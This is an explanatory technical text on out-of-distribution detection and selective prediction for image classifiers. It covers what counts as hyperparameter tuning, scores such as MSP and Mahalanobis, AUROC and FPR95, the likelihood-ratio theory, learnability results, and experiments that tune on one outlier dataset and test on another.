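# Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Prediction Without Hyperparameter Tuning

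## Classifiers, rejection and what counts as tuning

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained classifier comes from a different distribution than the classifier's training data. An image classifier built for ten kinds of animal will eventually receive a photo of an eleventh kind, a photo of a car park, or a frame from a broken camera. The classifier would label any of these as one of the ten animals, but a detector lets the system withhold that answer and pass the image to a person. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID).

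A detector computes a numerical score for every input and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. A higher score means that the input is more likely OOD, though some papers flip the sign. Most published detectors also have hyperparameters, which are constants that someone has to choose because training does not determine them. People usually choose them by collecting some OOD examples and keeping the values that work best on those examples. A hospital or a carmaker seldom has such examples, and the ones it has may look nothing like the OOD inputs it receives a year later. Researchers are therefore interested in detectors that need no tuning, though that phrase has quite different meanings in different papers.

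### From an image to a probability

A neural network classifier works in three stages. Its layers turn an image $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, a list of $D$ numbers ($D$ is 512 in ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, and 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50). A last linear layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit $L_c = w_c \cdot \phi(x) + b_c$. The softmax function then turns the $C$ logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

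$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{L_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{L_j}}$$

People read $p_c$ as the probability of class $c$, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest value.

The probabilities of the known classes add up to one whatever the image shows, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these". Training makes this worse, because the standard loss, the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, keeps falling until the probability $p_y$ of the correct class $y$ reaches one. In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the overconfidence of ordinary networks to this loss, because minimising it drives the output towards zero entropy, with nearly all the probability on a single class. The loss is computed only on training images, so it does not constrain the output for any others.

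The length of the feature vector also affects the top probability. If we ignore the offsets $b_c$ and three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.67. If an unusual image produces features in the same direction but five times as long, the logits become 10, 5 and 0, and the top probability rises to 0.993, although these features lie far from those of the training images.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tested several popular networks trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. Given pictures of things outside ImageNet's classes and an image of pure noise, the networks assigned high probabilities to arbitrary classes. An obvious remedy is to add a "none" class, but the paper's authors distrust it because it is unclear whether "none" should cover every other possible array of pixels or only natural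 photographs. They also argue that no finite sample captures that variety, and that a model that did capture it would have to be far more complex. They concede that the idea can work tolerably on low-dimensional problems.

### Foreign inputs and wrong answers

OOD detection assesses whether an input is foreign to the training distribution, while selective prediction, also called selective classification, assesses whether the classifier's answer is likely to be wrong. Either can be a reason to refuse the input. A selective classifier answers only some inputs. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is its error rate on those inputs.

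A scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 is ID for a classifier of handwritten digits, because the training set contains plenty like it. A good OOD detector therefore accepts it, but a good selective classifier rejects it because the prediction would be close to a guess. Conversely, a photograph of a brass 7 on a front door is OOD for a classifier trained on scanned handwriting, so a good OOD detector rejects it, even though the classifier may still read it correctly.

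*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes two reasons why OOD detection is not enough to make a classifier reliable. Even a perfect detector accepts every ID input that the classifier gets wrong, and actual detectors also reject ID inputs that the classifier gets right.

The goals can also conflict in training. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, once normally and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at detecting scanned MNIST digits as OOD, but its softmax confidence was a poorer guide to its own mistakes on CIFAR-100. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports a similar tension among scores applied after training. When OOD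 inputs and wrong ID answers are both penalized, better OOD detection often makes the combined result worse, and the ranking of methods changes with the share of OOD inputs and the relative penalties for the two errors.

Li and colleagues conclude that a system should use two scores, each with its own threshold, one to decide whether the input is ID and one to decide whether to trust the label. In their experiments, the separate OOD score helped noticeably when the OOD images were very unlike the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

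### Two scores

The simplest detector reuses the classifier's own confidence. The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, becomes a score once its sign is right:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, the classifier's highest class probability, as the baseline for out-of-distribution detection, and papers still compare against it. It needs only the trained classifier. It also works for selective prediction, since a low score can mean either an out-of-distribution input or a hard in-distribution one, but the score can't distinguish the two.

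The Mahalanobis score uses the features instead. Let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector of the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ a single covariance matrix that describes how features scatter around their class averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, with each direction rescaled by the scatter:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \; (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

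The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. Both $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma$ are computed by formula from the labelled training data.

Once the stretched feature vector from the earlier example lies well beyond the class averages, stretching it further lowers $s_{\text{MSP}}$, because the classifier becomes more confident, but raises $s_{\text{Maha}}$, because the vector moves further from every class. Mahalanobis++, a recent variant by Müller and Hein, first divides each feature vector by its length. This discards the information in the length but still improves detection on many networks.

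### Near, far, AUROC and FPR95

Researchers sort OOD data into near and far, though no measured distance defines the boundary. Near OOD data resembles the training data, for example photographs of the same general kind but of classes left out of training. Far OOD data differs more obviously. OpenOOD, the most common benchmark, lists which datasets are near and which are far, and Lee and Kang (2026) follow its lists in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. With ImageNet as the ID data, SSB-hard and NINCO (two collections of photographs) are near, while iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O are far. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are near, while MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (scenes) are far.

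Two numbers summarise how well a score separates ID from OOD. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{OOD}}) > s(x_{\text{ID}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P\big(s(x_{\text{OOD}}) = s(x_{\text{ID}})\big)$$

Chance gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. Only the ordering of the scores matters, so taking a logarithm or multiplying by ten changes nothing. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. (The "false positives" are foreign inputs that pass as ordinary ones.)

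Lee and Kang computed AUROC and FPR95 for many detectors on 11 public ImageNet classifiers and on six architectures that they trained on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives the two averages in that order, in percent.

| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.2 / 73.2 | 85.2 / 53.6 | 78.1 / 78.9 | 75.0 / 83.6 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9 / 64.0 | 92.3 / 34.4 | 75.4 / 82.3 | 81.2 / 68.9 |

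AUROC can make a detector look more reliable than it is. MSP averages an AUROC of 82.0% over the five ImageNet test sets, which means it ranks an out-of-distribution photograph as more anomalous than an in-distribution one in about four of five pairs. But its average FPR95 is 61.5%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution photographs also accepts most of the out-of-distribution ones.

On CIFAR-100, MSP does worse on far data than on near data, so the labels describe how the datasets look to a person, and "far" data may be harder for a given score to detect. Mahalanobis++ does worse than MSP on near data there but better on far data. The averages also hide large differences between classifiers. On MobileNetV3, a compact network for phones, Mahalanobis++ reaches an AUROC of 72.0% on the ImageNet test sets, against 80.4% for MSP. Choosing between the two scores after seeing such results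 is a form of tuning.

### Where a constant gets its value

It is useful to know what data was used to choose any constant. The choice may be based on OOD samples, ID data or unlabelled inputs collected during operation, or the constant may be a published default. Some methods have no constant.

The oldest way to tune an OOD detector is to choose its hyperparameters on OOD samples. ODIN, an early successor to MSP, divides the logits by a temperature and shifts each image by a small step $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, which tends to help ID images more than OOD ones. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, point out that ODIN's temperature and $\varepsilon$ were set on samples from the same dataset used for testing, separately for every pair of ID and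 OOD datasets. The original Mahalanobis detector combined several layers with fitted weights and borrowed ODIN's step, and explicit OOD samples were likewise suggested for setting the weights and the step size.

Benchmarks now use a milder form of this. OpenOOD designates one OOD dataset for choosing constants, and papers then report results on every test set. Lee and Kang note that the designated sets, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100, are also among the reported test sets.

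The choice of tuning set can determine which detector performs best. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several leading detectors on different predefined OOD sets in turn and measured FPR95 on the same test data each time. The results varied enough to change the detectors' ranking. Shafaei and colleagues had already explained why this should happen. A rule fitted to separate ID data from one sample of outliers can overfit to that sample, and the outliers in an application need not resemble it.

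A method tuned only on ID data can still depend on a value that someone guessed, unless ID data also determine that value. Mondal and colleagues train copies of the classifier with some classes left out and use the missing classes as OOD data. Other researchers create proxy outliers, such as images of random noise, or ID images with an adversarial perturbation (a faint change, computed from the network itself, that increases its loss). Each of these substitutes requires choosing a constant, such as the number of classes to leave out, the noise level or the size of the perturbation. Mondal and colleagues found that performance varied significantly with the noise level, which earlier papers had presumably picked by hand. Techapanurak and colleagues observe that adversarial examples were proposed as a way to avoid OOD samples for the Mahalanobis detector, with no discussion of how large the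 perturbation should be. Mondal and colleagues try to set such values without OOD samples, by checking each candidate on freshly drawn simulated data.

Inputs logged in operation are another resource. They have no ID or OOD labels, and an unknown share of them, called the contamination fraction $\pi$, is OOD. These inputs are valuable because they come from the environment where the detector has to work, but they are available only after the system has started running.

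A deployer can copy a published default from a paper without tuning it, but the evidence for that default may still come from OOD data. Macêdo and colleagues propose a training loss called IsoMax, in which the logits are distances to learned class centres. During training they multiply the distances by a constant, the entropic scale, which they drop before use. They set the scale to 10 and describe the method as free of hyperparameter tuning. The same paper compares OOD detection at scales of 1, 3 and 10 for a network trained on house numbers, and detection improves at each step. So IsoMax users need no OOD data themselves, but the case for choosing 10 rests on OOD benchmarks. This is probably not a serious problem here, since the paper also shows results levelling off from 10 upwards across several datasets and models, and a value on a plateau is unlikely to be a fit to one dataset. The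 same group also set the initial class centres to zero after finding that standard initialisations made OOD detection unstable, and a list of hyperparameters would not include that choice.

Other defaults need to be adapted before they transfer well between classifiers. The detector MahaVar, by Kim and Yoon, starts from the nearest-class distance and subtracts a constant $\alpha$ times the variance of the distances to all classes. Lee and Kang found that the best $\alpha$ was 0.0761 for version 1 of a public ResNet-50 and 0.0073 for version 2, although the two differ only in their training recipe. Part of the gap comes from units. If the rescaled features double in length, every squared distance grows fourfold and the variance sixteenfold, so the best $\alpha$ shrinks by a factor of four. Lee and Kang then rewrote the published value in a unit-free form, using a ratio measured on each classifier's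 training data. With this change, MahaVar beat Mahalanobis++ on all 11 ImageNet classifiers, though by only 0.03 points of AUROC on one of them.

### Choices without a number attached

The remaining detectors have no constant. They include MSP and the scaled cosine similarity of Techapanurak and colleagues, which scores an input by the angle between its features and the weights of each class. They claim only that their method has no hyperparameter "associated with OOD detection". They found by experiment that one final layer detects better than two, and that the network does better without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) on that layer. These choices concern architecture and training, but they reflect OOD results on standard benchmarks, just as IsoMax's 10 does.

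The choice of layer is one of these hidden constants. The Mahalanobis score can be computed from the features of any layer, and using the last one is only a convention. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports the score at every layer of a ResNet-18 on photographs of skin lesions, where the OOD images contain pen marks in different colours. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black at most layers, but at some settings the advantage vanished. For each kind of artefact, the study kept the setting that performed best on average. This is a fair way to compare methods at their best, but a clinic cannot choose a setting this way if it does not know which pen its staff will use next.

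Preprocessing also counts as tuning. Mahalanobis++ divides features by their length, which adds no hyperparameter, but this step was chosen because it improved OOD detection. Cropping and resizing can affect results as much as any part of the score. Techapanurak and colleagues found that the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images widely used as OOD data had a black frame two pixels wide. Because a detector could get better results by picking up on the frame, they tested with and without it.

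The training recipe may be the largest hidden choice. The energy score, $-\log \sum_c e^{L_c}$, has no constant in its usual form. In Lee and Kang's experiments, its average AUROC was 83.6% on ResNet-50 version 1 but 52.5%, barely better than chance, on version 2. MSP fell from 81.1% to 77.5%, while Mahalanobis++ rose from 84.9% to 87.6%. Anyone who selects a recipe after seeing such results is tuning on OOD data, even if the detector's formula contains no constant.

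If every such decision counts as tuning, no detector is free of it, and the term is no longer useful. It seems more sensible to fix the classifier first, call a detector constant-free if its score then leaves nothing to choose, and treat the formula's design as another published default. Lee and Kang measured how much the choices built into a formula matter, using their own constant-free score, VarRatio, which compares the nearest-class distance with the variance across classes. The formula contains an exponent, fixed at 1, and a floor set by the class averages. They varied both and picked the best combination for each ImageNet classifier on the test data itself, which favours tuning as much as possible. The median gain was 0.19 points of AUROC, and the largest was 1.64. The Mahalanobis family also involves a small correction that stabilises $\Sigma$, and varying its strength on five classifiers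 changed the AUROC by at most 0.14 points. Effects this small matter little, but a temperature or mixing weight that shifts tenfold between two versions of one network is a serious concern.

### The threshold

A score with no constants to tune only ranks inputs, so the deployer also needs a cut-off to reject any of them. Shafaei and colleagues count this cut-off as the single free parameter of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector. In their evaluation, they choose the cut-off that best separates ID data from one outlier dataset, which means even MSP is tuned on OOD samples.

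ID data can fix the threshold instead. Take $n$ ID inputs that the classifier did not train on, compute their scores, and place the threshold at the smallest value $t$ that leaves at most a chosen share $a$ of them above it:

$$t_a = \min\Big\{\, t : \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,s(x_i) \le t\,] \ge 1 - a \Big\}$$

With $a = 0.05$ the system rejects about 5% of ordinary inputs, and FPR95 uses this same threshold. The threshold has to be set on fresh inputs because a network is usually more confident on images it trained on. Those images tend to get lower scores, so a threshold based on them would reject more than 5% of ordinary inputs in use. With 1,000 fresh inputs, the sampling error in the rejection rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and finite-sample guarantees can make the statement about the rejection rate exact.

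Someone still has to choose the rate $a$. But $a$ is a stated false-alarm rate, so a deployer can set it from known quantities, such as how many ordinary cases the staff can check by hand each day, without having to imagine future outliers. Setting a similar threshold for selective prediction also requires class labels, because without them there is no way to tell which accepted answers were wrong.

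The quantile does not determine how many foreign inputs get through. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incoming images are foreign and that MSP performs at its ImageNet averages. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the system rejects 495 of the 9,900 ordinary images and catches about 39 of the 100 foreign ones. Staff then review about 534 images to find 39 foreign ones, and about 61 foreign images receive a confident label. The 5% rate holds only while ordinary inputs follow the same distribution as the $n$ inputs used to set the threshold. If a hospital replaces a scanner and its images change, the false-alarm rate could take any value.

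## Theory: why every detector assumes something about unfamiliar inputs

The share of foreign inputs that a detector catches depends on where those inputs lie. If a deployer knew their distribution, the best score would follow from a formula. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of ID inputs, meaning how thickly they cluster around $x$, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of OOD inputs. The best possible score is the ratio of the two:

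$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Rejecting a small region around $x$ causes false alarms in proportion to $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and catches outliers in proportion to $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. A detector therefore catches the most outliers at a fixed false-alarm rate by first rejecting the regions where the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is highest. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemma to OOD detection and notes that the ratio catches the largest share of outliers at every false-alarm rate. It therefore also has the highest AUROC.

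ID data say something about the denominator only. A tuning set supplies the numerator. The clearest case is a network that someone trains to tell ID images from a collection of outliers. If a share $\pi$ of its training images are outliers, its ideal output is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, r(x)}{\pi\, r(x) + 1 - \pi}$$

This rises with $r(x)$ for any $\pi$, so it ranks inputs exactly as the ratio does. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) proves that several methods that train on outliers, including an extra "none" class and a version of the energy score, produce this same ranking. The ranking is optimal if the outliers encountered in use follow the same distribution as the training outliers. Choosing a single temperature on a tuning set uses the same information more crudely, since it only picks the best of the few rankings the detector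 can produce.

Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to spread its probabilities evenly on outliers, deviates from the ratio even in the ideal case, because its top probability mixes familiarity with certainty about the class. With ten classes, an input that is 90% likely to be ID but equally likely to belong to either of two classes gets a top probability of 0.46. An input that is only 50% likely to be ID but whose class is obvious gets 0.55, so it is wrongly ranked as more familiar. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found little practical difference when they trained all these methods in the same way.

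### Tuning on the wrong side

Suppose each input is a single number. ID inputs follow $N(0,1)$, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the tuning outliers follow $N(3,1)$. The ratio is $r(x) = e^{3x - 4.5}$, which rises with $x$, so the best detector rejects large values. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common and both errors are equally bad, it should reject inputs above 1.5, where $r(x) > 1$. This threshold catches 93.3% of the outliers and wrongly rejects 6.7% of ID inputs. The detector's AUROC is 98.3%.

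Suppose the outliers in operation instead follow $N(-3,1)$, just as far from the ID data but on the other side. The same rule catches about 3 in a million of them, and the AUROC drops to 1.7%, far below chance. A check on fresh ID data would not reveal the failure, because the false-alarm rate stays at 6.7%.

A deployer who distrusts the tuning set could reject anything far from zero in either direction. Rejecting beyond ±1.96 catches about 85% of either kind of outlier with 5% false alarms. A one-sided rule with the same false-alarm rate would catch 91% of the outliers around 3, so covering both directions lowers the detection rate for those outliers by about six percentage points.

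The two-sided rule misses outliers near zero. For example, a faulty sensor that keeps returning roughly its average reading might produce outliers from a narrow bell curve around zero, say with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rule would catch practically none of them. Ranking by distance from zero is optimal when outliers are an even mix of the two groups at 3 and −3, or when they are spread evenly over a wide interval. Dropping the tuning set removed the assumption that outliers lie on the right, but the rule still relies on the assumption that they are not concentrated near zero.

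### The numerator in a constant-free score

With one class and one feature, the Mahalanobis score in this example is simply $x^2$, and the ±1.96 rule is the Mahalanobis detector with a threshold of 3.84. An appendix to *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues more generally that the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio if the features of every class form a Gaussian cloud with a shared covariance and the OOD density is constant over the region of interest. This is exact only for one class. With several, the ID density is a sum over all the clouds, and the nearest distance approximates it well only if the clouds are well separated and the classes are about equally common.

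The same assumption underlies any detector that ranks inputs by low ID density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that this ranking has the best possible AUROC in any representation where OOD data are uniform. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that an exact density model ranks images the same way as a network trained to tell ID images from uniform noise. They doubt that learning to separate photographs from noise helps much in detecting photographs of other things, and for raw pixels this seems right. Uniformity is more plausible in a feature space, but it is still a guess about data the deployer does not have.

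Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the scale used for the inputs, which is the central point of *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020). In the running example, suppose we replace each number $x$ with its percentile under $N(0,1)$. This step is reversible, so it loses no information, but it spreads the ID inputs evenly between 0 and 1. Every input then has the same ID density, so a density detector's AUROC falls to 50%. The ratio doesn't change, because the new scale multiplies both densities at each input by the same factor.

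Other researchers choose the numerator explicitly. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) estimates the ratio with proxy outliers, because the true numerator would have to cover every class missing from the training data. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives transformations of a classifier's features from assumed ID and OOD distributions, so different assumptions about the OOD distribution lead to different detectors.

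### A blind spot for every score

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no score-based detector works against every OOD distribution. A score reduces each input to one number, so many different inputs share each score. Moving probability among inputs with equal scores can therefore create an OOD distribution whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the ID data. The detector then flags OOD inputs exactly as often as ID inputs, which is no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector has the exact ID density.

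Their illustration uses a two-dimensional bell curve as the ID data. They move every point onto a diagonal line but keep its distance from the centre the same. The points now form a line instead of a cloud, but a density-based detector cannot tell the two apart because the density depends only on distance from the centre.

The paper is mainly about a puzzle in generative models, which learn the density of their training images. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Some researchers had concluded that house numbers have high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution but occupy so little volume that sampling never produces one. Similarly, in a long series of flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the single most likely sequence is all heads, but nearly every actual sequence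 has about 75% heads. On this view, a detector should check whether an input's likelihood is typical, not whether it is high.

Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation because it requires the two distributions to overlap, in which case no detector can separate them perfectly. Overlap also allows a bad density model to beat a perfect one, which they demonstrated with two copies of the image generator Glow. They treated the first copy as the true source of ID data, so that they knew the true density exactly, and briefly trained the second on 40,000 samples from the first. With photographs of celebrities as OOD data, the true density had an AUROC of 96% and the poor copy 98%. The copy's errors happened to lower the density of the faces more than that of the ID images, which had the same effect as a suitable numerator.

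They blame estimation error instead, and show that a small amount is enough. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 foreign images that should have probability zero. A model wrongly spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the foreign images. Each foreign image then has a probability of one in a million, and each ID image has slightly less. The model therefore ranks every foreign image as more familiar than every ID image, even though 99% of the images it generates are ID images and its average log-likelihood on ID data has fallen only from −13.816 to −13.826.

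This view contradicts the 2020 argument that even perfect density models fail. The two views differ on whether out-of-distribution images have exactly zero density under the ID distribution. If they do, no change of scale can raise their density above that of ID images, and a perfect density model would detect them all. Zhang and colleagues find zero density plausible for house numbers and CIFAR-10, but concede that it can't be tested.

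### Learning a detector from ID data

An assumption about outliers can allow for several possible distributions. The question is then whether ID data are enough to find a detector that works well for all of them. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this question. A domain $D$ is a mixture, in some proportion, of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution, and a domain space is the set of domains that might occur. The learner chooses a rule from a set $H$, and each rule either assigns an input to a known class or rejects it. The risk $R_D(h)$ of a rule $h$ is its average loss on $D$, which counts both wrong classes and wrong decisions to accept or reject.

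The learner $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID examples and no OOD examples. OOD detection is learnable if some learner satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[ R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h) \Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every domain in the space. With enough ID data, the learner must come arbitrarily close to the best rule in $H$, whichever domain it faces.

The obstacle comes from the contamination fraction $\pi$, which ID data do not reveal. Write $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ for a rule's risk on ID and OOD inputs. For learning to be possible at every $\pi$, the best achievable risks must satisfy a linear condition:

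$$\inf_{h} \big[(1-\pi) R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi R^{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\pi) \inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi \inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The Gaussian example violates this condition. Accepting everything makes $R^{\text{in}}$ zero, and rejecting everything makes $R^{\text{out}}$ zero, so the right-hand side is always zero. But at $\pi = 0.5$ the best rule errs on 6.7% of inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that overlap between ID and OOD inputs breaks the condition whenever $H$ contains a rule with zero ID risk and another with zero OOD risk. They also prove that no learner can succeed over all possible domains unless all rules in $H$ accept and reject the same inputs.

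*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a detector still needs an assumption about the outliers when it only has to rank inputs well. AUROC measures this ranking and does not depend on $\pi$. The best AUROC is 98.3% against outliers around 3, and also 98.3% against outliers around −3. A learner with only ID data must return one ranking for both cases. If that ranking reached 98.3% against each group, it would also reach 98.3% against an even mix of them. But the best ranking for the mix, by distance from zero, reaches only 96.7%, so no ranking is best against both groups. Unlabelled deployment inputs would provide some evidence about the outliers, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that they cannot be used to distinguish drifting ID data from outliers that resemble the ID tail.

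### When learning is possible

Banning overlap does not by itself make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, learning over all non-overlapping domains is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since the number of different 32 by 32 pixel colour images is finite, at about $10^{7398}$. A learner could memorise its training images and reject everything else, but in the worst case it would need a sample comparable in size to the number of possible images.

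More useful guarantees restrict the outliers further. If there are only finitely many possible ID distributions and inputs are bounded, learning is possible exactly when $H$ meets a compatibility condition: for each ID distribution, $H$ must contain a rule that is nearly optimal both on ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Another positive result requires that some rule in $H$ makes no errors and that the even mixture of ID and OOD inputs has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere. If ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, the outliers must then fill all the space that ID inputs leave empty, with density between $2/b$ and $2b$, which is a looser version of the uniform assumption.

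Fang and colleagues also define far OOD detection as the case where ID and OOD inputs occupy regions at least $\tau$ apart. A nearest-neighbour detector can then learn the task if inputs lie in a closed and bounded region and the ID classes are themselves learnable. They leave near OOD detection as an open question because the regions may overlap.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition from uniform learnability, where one sample size must suffice for every domain in the space, to non-uniform learnability, where the required sample size can depend on the domain. They also allow the learner to know $\pi$. Overlap alone then no longer rules out learning. For example, if the only possible domain is the pair $N(0,1)$ and $N(3,1)$ in equal parts, the learner can return the threshold 1.5 without looking at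 any data. They found the following for cases where some rule makes no errors.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum diameter |
| ID or OOD density is smooth, with known constants | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum diameter |
| ID region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
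| ID region is convex and ID inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The result in the first row strengthens the earlier impossibility result, which applied only to limited sets of rules, and disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many domains. A learner must either reject too many ID inputs to guard against all of them or risk accepting OOD inputs. No learner can guarantee an expected error below $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 25% when half of the inputs are OOD.

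The positive results use simple learners. When the gap $\tau$ between ID data and outliers is known, the learner accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example. It never accepts an outlier, and it raises fewer false alarms as training examples accumulate. But $\tau$ cannot be determined from ID data, so the theorem only helps someone who already knows how far away the outliers are. In the convex case, the learner doesn't need $\tau$ and accepts every input inside the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the training examples. This assumes that ID inputs form a convex region, which raw photographs do not, since the average of two cat pictures is usually not a cat picture.

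### From theorems to natural data

"Not learnable" means that no learner approaches the best possible result in every permitted case, but a detector can still perform well. In the Gaussian example, ranking by distance from zero falls only 1.6 points short of the best AUROC for outliers on either side, even though those two cases are enough to make the problem formally unlearnable.

The proofs also allow worst-case outliers. A hospital's unfamiliar scans are unlikely to line up on a diagonal that preserves their density. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, or because typical cases are easier than the worst one. That is plausible, but they leave it for future work, and the positive theorems don't establish it. A finite sample cannot show that two kinds of image never overlap, or how wide the gap between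 them is. Images of house numbers and animals probably don't overlap, but scans of a new disease might overlap with scans of a familiar one that looks similar.

We also can't calculate from the theorems how much a badly chosen tuning set worsens detection. The drop from 98.3% to 1.7% happened because the example placed the new outliers exactly opposite the old ones. Photographs of textures and of house numbers may have enough in common that constants tuned on one also work on the other. Only experiments that tune on one dataset and test on another can measure how often this happens.

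## Experiments that tune on one OOD dataset and test on another

Two older detectors, ODIN (Liang, Li and Srikant) and the Mahalanobis detector (Kimin Lee and colleagues, 2018), recur in these experiments. The researchers originally tuned each detector's hyperparameters on samples from the same OOD dataset they then tested it on. Others have since measured how much of the performance remains when the tuning samples come from another source.

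### ODIN and the 2018 Mahalanobis detector

ODIN adds a temperature $T$ and a pixel shift of size $\varepsilon$ to MSP. If $S_T(x)$ is the top probability at temperature $T$, the shifted image $\tilde{x}$ and its score are

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_T(x)\big), \qquad s_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = 1 - S_T(\tilde{x})$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ lists how steeply $\log S_T$ rises with each pixel, and ODIN uses only the signs.

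The temperature affects which images look out-of-distribution, even without the pixel shift. Suppose one image has logits 5, 4 and 0 and another has logits 4, 1.5 and 1.5. At $T = 1$ their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.86, so the first looks more out-of-distribution. At $T = 10$ they are 0.398 and 0.391, so the second does. ODIN's constants were chosen separately for every pair of datasets, as Techapanurak and colleagues noted, so two rows of a published ODIN table may describe two different detectors.

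The 2018 Mahalanobis detector has more to fit, because it gives each layer $\ell$ its own weight $a_\ell$ when it adds up the nearest-class distances $M_\ell$ of the shifted image:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} a_\ell \, M_\ell(\tilde{x})$$

Logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups with a weighted sum, fits the weights $a_\ell$ to ID and OOD images. Lee and Kang point out that this gives the detector a separate set of weights for each OOD dataset. A deployed system needs a single set, chosen before its inputs are known.

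### A test with three datasets

Shafaei and colleagues designed an evaluation called OD-test to imitate that situation. They train a detector on the training images of an ID dataset, then set its constants and cut-off to separate other ID images from one outlier dataset. They then test whether it can separate fresh ID images from a second outlier dataset not used for tuning. Half of the test images are ID, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

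They used seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to 96-by-96-pixel photographs, and added two kinds of random noise as outliers. They tested each detector on all 308 compatible triplets of datasets. For comparison, they ran the usual two-dataset test on all 46 pairs.

The clearest failure was a network trained directly to distinguish ID images from those in the first outlier dataset. Its accuracy was nearly perfect when the test outliers came from that dataset, but averaged 68% on a third dataset. If the network still accepted almost every ID image, 68% accuracy means it detected only about 36% of the new outliers. ODIN was the best method on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%. In general, the two-dataset test most overstated the accuracy of the detectors with the most freedom to adapt to the first outlier dataset.

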